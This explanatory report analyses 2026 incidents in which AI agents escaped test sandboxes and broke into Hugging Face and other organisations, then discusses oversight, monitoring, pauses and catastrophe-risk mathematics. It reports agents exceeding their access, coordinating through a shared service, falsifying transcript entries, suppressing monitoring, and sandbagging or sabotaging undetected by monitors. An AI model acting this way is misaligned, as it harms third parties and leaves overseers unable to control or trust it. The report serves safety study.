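The missing safeguards also made the attack worse. OpenAI later ran auto-review on a sample of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These were preliminary experiments by the company itself, but they cast doubt on the need to switch off every safeguard. Filters that block all help with hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability, but a reviewer that blocked only attacks outside the assigned target could, in principle, leave the test intact.

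Two other conditions contributed to the attack. OpenAI let some agents work far longer than it lets customers' agents work, and the longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. Hugging Face also had weaknesses, including two flaws in the software that processed its datasets.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. That reasonably describes the first episodes in May. But by July, agents had already run into blocked tasks, exchanged messages and escaped to the internet, and some of OpenAI's staff had seen them do it. A risk analyst who used the May and June records would have estimated a far higher chance of another escape than one who treated these conditions as unrelated.

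### How long it took to find out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity from a separate episode, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. In one run that day, agents from another internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package service. They then took control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

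While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. On July 20 the two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into another company nine days after the main attack began, 12 days after the agents first reached the internet that month, and 55 days after May 26, when agents first got online through the package service.

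The transcripts weren't fully reliable. In about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran as different ones. All the falsified entries the researchers found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out other falsifications that were better hidden. In every case they saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people, but the false entries could still have misled a human reviewer.

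### Other agents that got out

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On July 30, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, with the earliest breach in April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One of the models also published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

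In another case, agents entered a Medicare portal on June 18, and nobody told the government until September 10. California also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes, an agent in a training run there got out and used an outside chatbot.

| Episode | Cause | Duration | Found by | Delay | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Impossible tasks and a shared service with flaws | About two and a half days | Hugging Face | 9 days until OpenAI identified its agents | Credentials, internal data and source code taken |
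| Anthropic's models at three organisations, from April | Misconfigured tests | — | Anthropic | Three to four months from the earliest breach to disclosure | Three break-ins; harmful package on 15 systems |
| Medicare portal, June | — | — | — | 84 days until the government knew | Entry to a government system |
| OpenAI's agent and an outside chatbot, September (alleged) | Escape from a strengthened sandbox | Over two hours | OpenAI | Minutes | Unauthorised use of the chatbot |

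The delays can't be ranked directly because they measure different things. A developer may know about a breach long before it tells the victim, and the victim may know long before the public does. The September episode also shows that a developer can detect an escape quickly and still be slow to stop it. According to the complaint, OpenAI noticed the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until people stepped in.

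Outside testers can cause incidents too. Meta and Google both had incidents during tests run by the security firm Irregular. A testing firm that makes a mistake in its setup can repeat it with every developer whose models it tests. In October, agents run by Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, for weaknesses. Probing is less serious than breaking in, but the Hugging Face attack began that way.

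### How often do agents overstep?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, so 8.2% of runs had at least one. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%. Incident records can't be used to calculate such a share because they lack the total number of runs.

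The safeguards were off for this test, so the rate is weak evidence about the products that people use. OpenAI later measured how often its models, when tested on ExploitGym, attacked computers outside their assigned target. In preliminary experiments, that rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models had the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's products. OpenAI measured different behaviour in a different test, so the same factor may not apply to the Institute's result. If it did, 8.2% would fall to less than 0.1%.

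The rate is more informative about testing inside a laboratory, where developers also switch off safeguards and may launch tens of thousands of agents at once. At a rate of 8.2%, 820 of every 10,000 runs would include an unsanctioned action. Most of these actions might be harmless, but the developer would need a way to find the few that weren't.

The press has also reported much larger numbers. Axios reported in September that tens of thousands of episodes were under investigation. That isn't a count of break-ins, since some episodes may turn out to be minor or false alarms. OpenAI has used AI models to search millions of past runs for misbehaviour. If the models wrongly flagged 1 in 100 of 2 million harmless runs, they would produce 20,000 false alarms.

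### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The figure of 80 incidents comes from this complaint, which says OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, and some coverage has reported these as 80 cyberattacks. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as separate attacks.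 OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public when the state sued. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the state's number is also higher than the number outside researchers have found.

The number is hard to interpret without a description of the other incidents. A loss of control might mean that an agent loaded a web page it should not have been able to reach, or that it compromised a company's servers. According to the complaint, OpenAI withheld the details and answered the state's subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

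OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that California's suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said that the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. Other developers have had similar incidents, but that is a weak defence against the charge that OpenAI ignored its own warnings.

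The state claims that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". The best evidence for this is OpenAI's timeline, especially the decision on June 27 to let the test continue. The timeline fits less well with another part of the complaint, where the state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, an internal alarm on July 19 started the investigation, and OpenAI told Hugging Face where the attack had come from. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack three days before the alarm, but OpenAI hadn't yet connected it with its own agents.

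California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also wants penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties could reach $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change practices would probably matter more.

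### Was this a "loss of control"?

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that faulty objectives and weak isolation are enough to explain these events, and she rejects "loss of control" as an explanation. Much of the evidence from July supports her. The agents were pursuing a passing score, many of them had tasks that nobody could pass honestly, and a flawed service let them out of the test environment. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

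Some of the behaviour is harder to explain as simply pursuing a score. Some agents described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and outside their task, then joined it anyway. Others gave up their own chance of passing to help agents they had never worked with. OpenAI says training had rewarded agents for collaborating through an official tool, and that they carried the habit over to the message board. That would still be a fault in training, as Khlaaf's view implies, but fixing the impossible tasks wouldn't remove it.

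The two descriptions are partly about different things. Khlaaf is explaining why the agents acted as they did. "Loss of control" can also mean that the developer couldn't control its agents, whatever the reason. For much of July, OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing and so couldn't stop them. The complaint uses the phrase in this sense when it counts more than 80 losses of control, even though it dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames the company's decisions.

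The phrase "loss of control" is confusing because people also use it for something far larger. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That is closer to the event that the June preprint gave a 12.8% chance, and sandbox escapes are not small examples of it. OpenAI shut down the July agents once it found them, and by July 25 it had stopped using the research model altogether.

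The escapes show that agents can get past isolation, cooperate without permission and tamper with records, which are some of the steps that could lead to a larger disaster. Associated Press reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It is still unknown whether the July agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover that question.

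## How do speed and weak oversight change the risk?

Speed and weak oversight probably raise the risk of an AI catastrophe in three ways. More faults get into systems that people use, faults go unnoticed for longer, and a single condition, such as a rushed launch, can weaken several safeguards at once. Good evidence shows that people are checking a smaller share of what AI systems produce, but hardly any evidence directly links speed to accidents.

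When a developer introduces more faults and takes longer to find them, the two effects multiply. In an invented example, a developer introduces 100 faults a month, reviewers catch 80, and each of the other 20 lasts two months before someone finds it, so about 40 undiscovered faults are in use at any time. If the developer doubles its output and introduces 200 faults a month, reviewers catch only 60% of them, and discovery takes three months, the number in use rises to about 240.

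Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the chance that a fault occurs from the chance that it goes on to do harm. Their formula for the expected loss from one decision is

P(fault) × P(harm, given the fault and the level of automation) × average damage

The automation score is the highest of three ratings, each from 0 to 1: how much the system decides by itself, how hard it is for people to override, and how slowly they detect its faults. A system that people can easily override but can't observe therefore still scores as highly automated.

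In Srivastava and Sah's main example, which uses illustrative numbers, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 loan applications a month and makes a mistake on 3% of them. Each mistake that gets through costs $50,000. If 85% get through, the lender loses about $1.28 million a month. If human reviewers cut that to 15%, it loses $225,000, so paying the reviewers $100,000 a month would still save it about $950,000. Srivastava and Sah leave testing against real data to future work and estimate that it would need more than 500 incidents.

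Srivastava and Sah's real-world example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On August 1, 2012, a software update reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah infer from the loss that the update had a 98% chance of failing. This is a mistake because it treats a single actual loss as if it were the average over many updates. Their formula is a sensible way to organise the question, but the Knight case doesn't provide a measured probability to use in it.

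The formula also assumes that more automation doesn't make faults more common. Srivastava and Sah concede that this may have been false at Knight, where heavy automation may have discouraged careful testing. If so, heavy automation made the fault both more likely and harder to stop.

### When one condition weakens every barrier

If four barriers around a sandbox each fail 10% of the time, and fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose that staff are in a rush 5% of the time, and that each barrier then fails 50% of the time. Reviewers skim, someone postpones a firewall repair, and the engineer on call approves sessions without reading them. An auditor who checked any one barrier over a whole year would find that it fails

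0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.12

or 12% of the time. Multiplying four such barriers together gives 0.12⁴, or about 1 in 4,800. But the barriers are only independent within each kind of period, so the analyst has to work out the joint failure rate for each period first and then take the average:

0.95 × 0.10⁴ + 0.05 × 0.50⁴ ≈ 0.0032

That is 0.32%, about fifteen times the auditor's answer. In 10,000 attempts spread evenly over the year, the developer should expect about 32 escapes instead of two, with about 31 of them during a rush.

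This changes which repairs are worth making. If the developer halves every barrier's failure rate in calm periods, from 10% to 5%, the chance that all four fail drops by only about 3%. Adding a fifth barrier that also fails half the time in a rush cuts the chance roughly in half, while adding one that fails 12% of the time, rushed or not, cuts it by a factor of more than eight. Halving the time staff spend in a rush nearly halves the risk, and it may cost less than any new barrier.

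Engineers seldom have enough data to do the calculation this way, so they often use a shortcut called the beta factor, which is the share of each barrier's failures that come from a cause that disables all the barriers together. If each barrier fails 10% of the time and the beta factor is 5%, all four fail together about 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often as they would if they were independent. For a new kind of system, engineers mostly have to guess the beta factor, because joint failures are too rare to provide enough data.

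The package service that OpenAI's test sandboxes shared was a common cause of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable. This addresses the risk from shared equipment but not the risk from haste, since the same people may still build and check all the barriers to the same deadline.

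### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. He argued that a dangerous system will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff are, if it is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

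Knight Capital is a good example of this. American regulators found that its staff, while trying to stop the losses, made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly.

AI laboratories are complex. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's package service as a message board, though nobody designed it for that. But laboratories are less tightly coupled than a reactor, whose fuel keeps producing heat after the operators shut it down. A developer can stop a training run and lose little except time and money. When events move too fast for a laboratory's staff, it is largely because the company has chosen long unattended runs, no automatic stop or a fixed launch date. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power, but for AI laboratories his theory better supports building in slack. The theory becomes more worrying once agents have spread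 to other people's computers, where the developer can't simply switch them off.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design allowed for no such damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, so engineers and managers gradually came to accept more of it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before, so nobody had to break a rule.

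OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let its hacking test continue looks similar to the case Vaughan documented, since staff had just seen agents passing messages through the package service. But Vaughan's case involved years of formal reviews, while the warnings at OpenAI came over several weeks. The people who saw one warning may not have known about the others, so poor communication would explain the decision just as well.

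Vaughan's idea of normalisation may fit a slower change better. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts were alarmed by the design of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes data through the same layers several times and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. That would be normalisation if each company compared its next design only with the previous one. So far people are objecting loudly, which suggests that the change has not yet become normal.

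A rival group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck could stop a landing. If these high-reliability organisations can run complex, tightly coupled systems safely for decades, accidents are not as inevitable as Perrow thought. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in 1993 against the history of American nuclear weapons, and found enough near misses to side mostly with Perrow.

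OpenAI has adopted at least one practice of this kind. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when on-call staff needed a reason to stop.

The comparison with aircraft carriers is otherwise discouraging. Carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, so they know what normal operation looks like. AI developers replace their most important equipment, the model, every few months, and the new one may fail in ways that the old one didn't.

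### Who checks the code?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes at least 75% of their new code. Some of that code trains the next models and builds the sandboxes that contain them, so human code review is one of the most important safeguards.

The most detailed evidence on how a surge in output affects review comes from an ordinary software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they go in). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

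| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If the share with no human review roughly tripled, from 11% to 32%, the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold.

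Reviewers had far more changes to read. The total number of changes that drew a human comment went up, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and outages. The measures are even less suited to tail risks, because a change with a fault that does nothing for two years and then takes down a whole system would count as a success in all of them. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on AI spending, so its figures may not be typical.

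Bodkin and colleagues looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI use. It fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% for accounts that submit changes in bulk, usually with automation. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes that used AI and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, spread over much more code.

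Neither study looked inside a leading AI laboratory, and the evidence from these laboratories is mostly anecdotal. For example, Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Public records can also understate oversight. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agent-written pull requests in popular projects, but someone may have read them without leaving a comment.

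Companies have mostly responded by having AI review the code too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggests that rising volume pushes developers towards AI reviewers, and finds no support for the idea that these reviewers solve the volume problem. An AI reviewer never gets tired, so it is a good barrier against haste. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, a fault it can't recognise will get past both stages, and the company will have replaced haste with another common cause of failure.

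### Monitoring the agents

Developers can also watch what an agent does and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide from the monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

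OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But the drop could also occur because the monitors missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. For example, if they caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if Astra behaved no better.

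A test in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is more reassuring because it measured actions. Researchers gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a decoy, which was a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. But a model that recognised the decoy as a trap would also avoid it.

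Before the July attack, OpenAI didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. That is a lot of computing power for a company in a race, and it gives a rival a reason to monitor less.

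Monitoring can also be less complete than it looks. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

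### Does speed itself cause accidents?

Nobody has shown that speed changes the risk. The developers whose agents broke into other organisations in 2026 were all moving fast, so there is no slow developer to compare them with. Their models also became much better at hacking over the same months, which could have led to more break-ins even at a slower pace. No one has established that a deadline influenced OpenAI's decision on June 27. At the company studied by He and colleagues, output per developer doubled, but the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

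A better test would compare the same developer at different times. Researchers could plant harmless faults in its code and see whether reviewers miss more of them in the weeks before a launch than in quieter weeks. They could also trigger test alarms in both periods and measure how long staff take to respond. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether its oversight notices. These experiments would also provide the numbers needed for the common-cause calculation. For now, the belief that speed is dangerous rests on a plausible mechanism and on evidence that one barrier, human review, has weakened. That justifies the experiments, and probably some caution in the meantime, but it isn't enough to estimate how much risk a faster schedule adds.

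### Promises and pauses

Developers usually blame competition for their pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company not to slow down alone. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

Promises have weakened under this pressure. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that year, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training.

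| Developer | What it stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28 |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet through a configuration error | Until October 1 |
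| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | Stricter security and alignment standards | At least six weeks |

None of these pauses stopped all work. The August pause covered "some aspects" of training, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI continued smaller runs and tests. Anthropic postponed pre-training until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's smaller research projects continue, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that they will make up for some of the delay. He also said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

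The pauses are good evidence that a large developer can stop important work for several weeks and survive. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after the largest stock market debut on record, when it might have been most anxious to please investors. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a developer would stop for six months, or while a rival was pulling ahead. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei still thinks a full halt is "both infeasible and undesirable". Each company also chose when to pause. A commitment with a fixed trigger, the kind Anthropic gave up, is worth more because it applies even when stopping is most inconvenient.

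During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. But the escape that led to the pause came only 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run with new security requirements.

Some executives think no coordinated slowdown is necessary. Reuters' *Ten days that changed course of AI* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued each laboratory should set its own pace, because liability for harm already gives it a strong incentive to be careful. This argument is reasonable for harms a company could afford to pay for, but it fails for the largest ones, because a company can't lose more than it has and so liability gives it no further incentive to prevent damage beyond that amount.

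### Learning from small failures

There is also a safety argument for releasing models early. OpenAI argued in 2023 that gradual releases give society time to adapt and let developers learn from mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low. Some evidence supports this. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it, and Replit separated its customers' databases after its agent wiped one. Commercial flying became very safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed their designs. If a developer kept its models private for years and then released a far more capable one, it would have to deal with all the unexpected problems at once.

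The argument holds only if people notice the small failures, the small failures share causes with the large ones, and the developer fixes those causes before the next model arrives. Speed makes the third condition harder to meet. Joe Benton, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic, told Reuters that if development continues at its present pace, "you can't see the problems fast enough to fix them". Someone can therefore believe in learning from releases and still want more time between them.

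The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that this kind of learning fails even when there is plenty of time for it, if most of the danger lies in the tail. He imagines a fire insurer that studies every big fire and finds a way to prevent others like it. After a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires. But the rare, ruinous fires have different causes, so they are as likely as ever. The insurer also no longer sees the fires that were big enough to alarm it but too small to bankrupt it.

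Suppose an AI developer has 100 small failures a year that cost $10,000 each, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that costs $10 billion. Its expected loss is $11 million a year. If it fixes the cause of every small failure, its incident record will be clean, but its expected loss will still be $10 million a year.

Critics of the insurer story object that if small fires and ruinous ones have nothing in common, the small ones were never a warning, and the insurer loses no information by preventing them. If they do have something in common, preventing the small ones should help with the large ones too. I think this objection is right about the two extremes, but many real cases fall in between. A small failure and a large one can share an underlying cause while differing in the details, and a developer in a hurry will tend to fix the details. OpenAI did this in early July, when it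 blocked the flaws it had found but kept the package service that connected the sandboxes, and agents were back on the internet within days.

Wentworth also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on giant losses. If a system has 100 parts and any six can combine to cause a new kind of failure, nobody can repair the combinations one by one. He counts a trillion of them, which includes the same six parts many times over. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups, which is still far too many. But most of those combinations may never cause trouble, and one good repair can remove millions of them, such as taking out a shared service or another part that everything else relies on.

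Another objection is that the largest technology companies built their products by releasing faulty software and fixing it. Wentworth answers that their products are still full of bugs, which is tolerable only because the bugs rarely kill anyone. So whether the objection holds for a given AI system depends on how bad its worst failure could be. Releasing first and fixing later suits a chatbot that recommends recipes much better than an agent that can break into computers.

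### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne conclude in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that, under certain assumptions, safety measures make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb high enough that the fall could kill her, so a kind onlooker should refuse.

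The argument about AI has the same four steps. First, a serious safety failure is certain to happen. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Third, safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when that failure happens. Fourth, we shouldn't do what we expect to make matters worse. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty step.

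The case against postponing failure rests mainly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose that an early failure would do 10 units of damage and a later one 50. If failure is certain either way, postponing it adds 40 units of damage. But if safety measures reduce the chance of the later failure to 10%, the expected damage is 5 units, half that of the early failure. The safety measures are the better choice whenever they bring the chance of the later failure below 20%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can ever get good enough, because it depends on fallible people and because preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing one. These are reasons for pessimism, but they don't make failure certain.

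They also consider whether people would learn from the first failure. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. This seems to assume the point in dispute, since someone who has learned from a fall doesn't start the next climb in the same position. They admit they have no decisive reply to the view that one terrible fall would end all climbing for good.

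The argument also doesn't support releasing early to learn from small mistakes. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, 200 times the number in California's law, and nobody would accept that many deaths in order to learn from them.

Some safeguards do mainly let a developer go faster, as their third step describes. OpenAI restarted its largest training run once its new security requirements were in place, and that run will presumably produce a more capable model. But many safeguards also reduce the damage when something goes wrong. Cappelen and colleagues compare these to handles fixed to a rock face, which help a climber up but also give her something to grab as she falls. A network that keeps an escaped agent away from other computers limits damage in this way, while a filter that only makes a model look safe enough to release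 mostly helps the developer go faster.

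## When does multiplying probability by damage mislead?

Multiplying probability by damage misleads when very rare events account for most of the average loss, when the calculation itself may be wrong, when harm builds up without any single accident, or when probabilities change faster than analysts update them. The problem in these cases is often bad inputs rather than the multiplication, but better inputs don't always exist.

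Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, multiplies probability by damage for what he calls "normal" AI risks. He puts their chance at 0.002% to 0.006% over a century and their potential cost at $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion. Dividing the cost by the probability gives damage of $72,000 trillion, roughly the value of eight billion lives at $9 million each. He treats existential risks separately because, in his model, society can respond to them only by forbidding the technology or accepting the danger.

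### When a few events carry most of the loss

Analysts often describe heavy-tailed losses with the Pareto distribution, named after an economist who used it for incomes. It has a smallest loss, m, and a tail index, a. For any amount x above m,

P(loss > x) = (m / x)ᵃ

A loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare when the index is 2, but only ten times as rare when the index is 1, so a lower index means a heavier tail.

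Suppose the smallest loss, m, is $1 million and the index, a, is 1.1. The average loss is m × a / (a − 1), or $11 million. About one loss in 100 exceeds $66 million, and the losses above that line average about $724 million. On average, then, a hundred losses add up to $1,100 million, and the worst 1% contribute about $724 million of that, or 66%. In general, the worst fraction q of losses accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/a) of the total.

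| Tail index | Average loss | Share from the worst 1% | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | 10% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 22% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 66% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | — | 1 in 32 |

There is a 37% chance that an analyst's records of 100 losses include none from the worst 1%. With a tail index of 1.1, a sample that misses them would average about $3.8 million, roughly a third of the true average.

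The average loss is infinite when the index is 1 or lower. At exactly 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million add about $2.3 million to the average. Losses between $10 million and $100 million are ten times as large but a tenth as likely, so they add the same amount. Every later tenfold band does too, so the sum grows without limit. With an index below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

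Real losses have a limit, because no accident can destroy more than the world contains. For mild tails, this limit is enough to make the average loss usable, since the limit's exact size has little effect. If the tail index is 2, the average stays at about $2 million whether the largest possible loss is $1 trillion or $100 trillion. If the index is 1.1, the higher limit raises the average by only about 12%.

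For very heavy tails, a limit on losses makes the average finite but not reliable. With an index of 0.5 and no losses above a limit B, the average is √(m × B). A limit of $1 trillion gives an average loss of $1 billion. Raising the limit to $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, increases the average tenfold to $10 billion, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about AI.

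Nobody knows the tail index for AI accidents, because too few large ones have happened to estimate it. In the earlier example of two companies with equal expected losses, we know both probabilities and both amounts. But with a heavy tail, even the expected loss may be little more than a guess about the worst case.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman thought heavy tails were hard to avoid in any problem where the worst outcomes are open-ended. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption for people about two centuries from now.

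The answer depends on how poor those people might be, since an extra unit is worth more to the poor. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly the unit's value rises as their consumption falls. If the coefficient is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them, and cutting it to 1% makes the unit 10,000 times as valuable. The economist finds what the guarantee is worth by multiplying the probability of each possible future by the value of an extra unit in that future, then adding up the results.

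If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve and the economist knows how wide the curve is, the total is finite, because the probability of extreme poverty falls faster than the value of the extra unit rises. But economists have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so there is always some chance that the true curve is much wider. Averaging over the possible widths produces Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails. On a bell curve of known width, the chance of a result six standard deviations below the average is about 1 in a billion. If the width is estimated from ten observations, the chance of a result six estimated standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 15,000.

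That change is enough to make the total infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. In the tail of the new curve, probability falls only as a power of the size of the shock, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. Extra observations make the probability fall faster, but the total stays infinite after any finite number of them.

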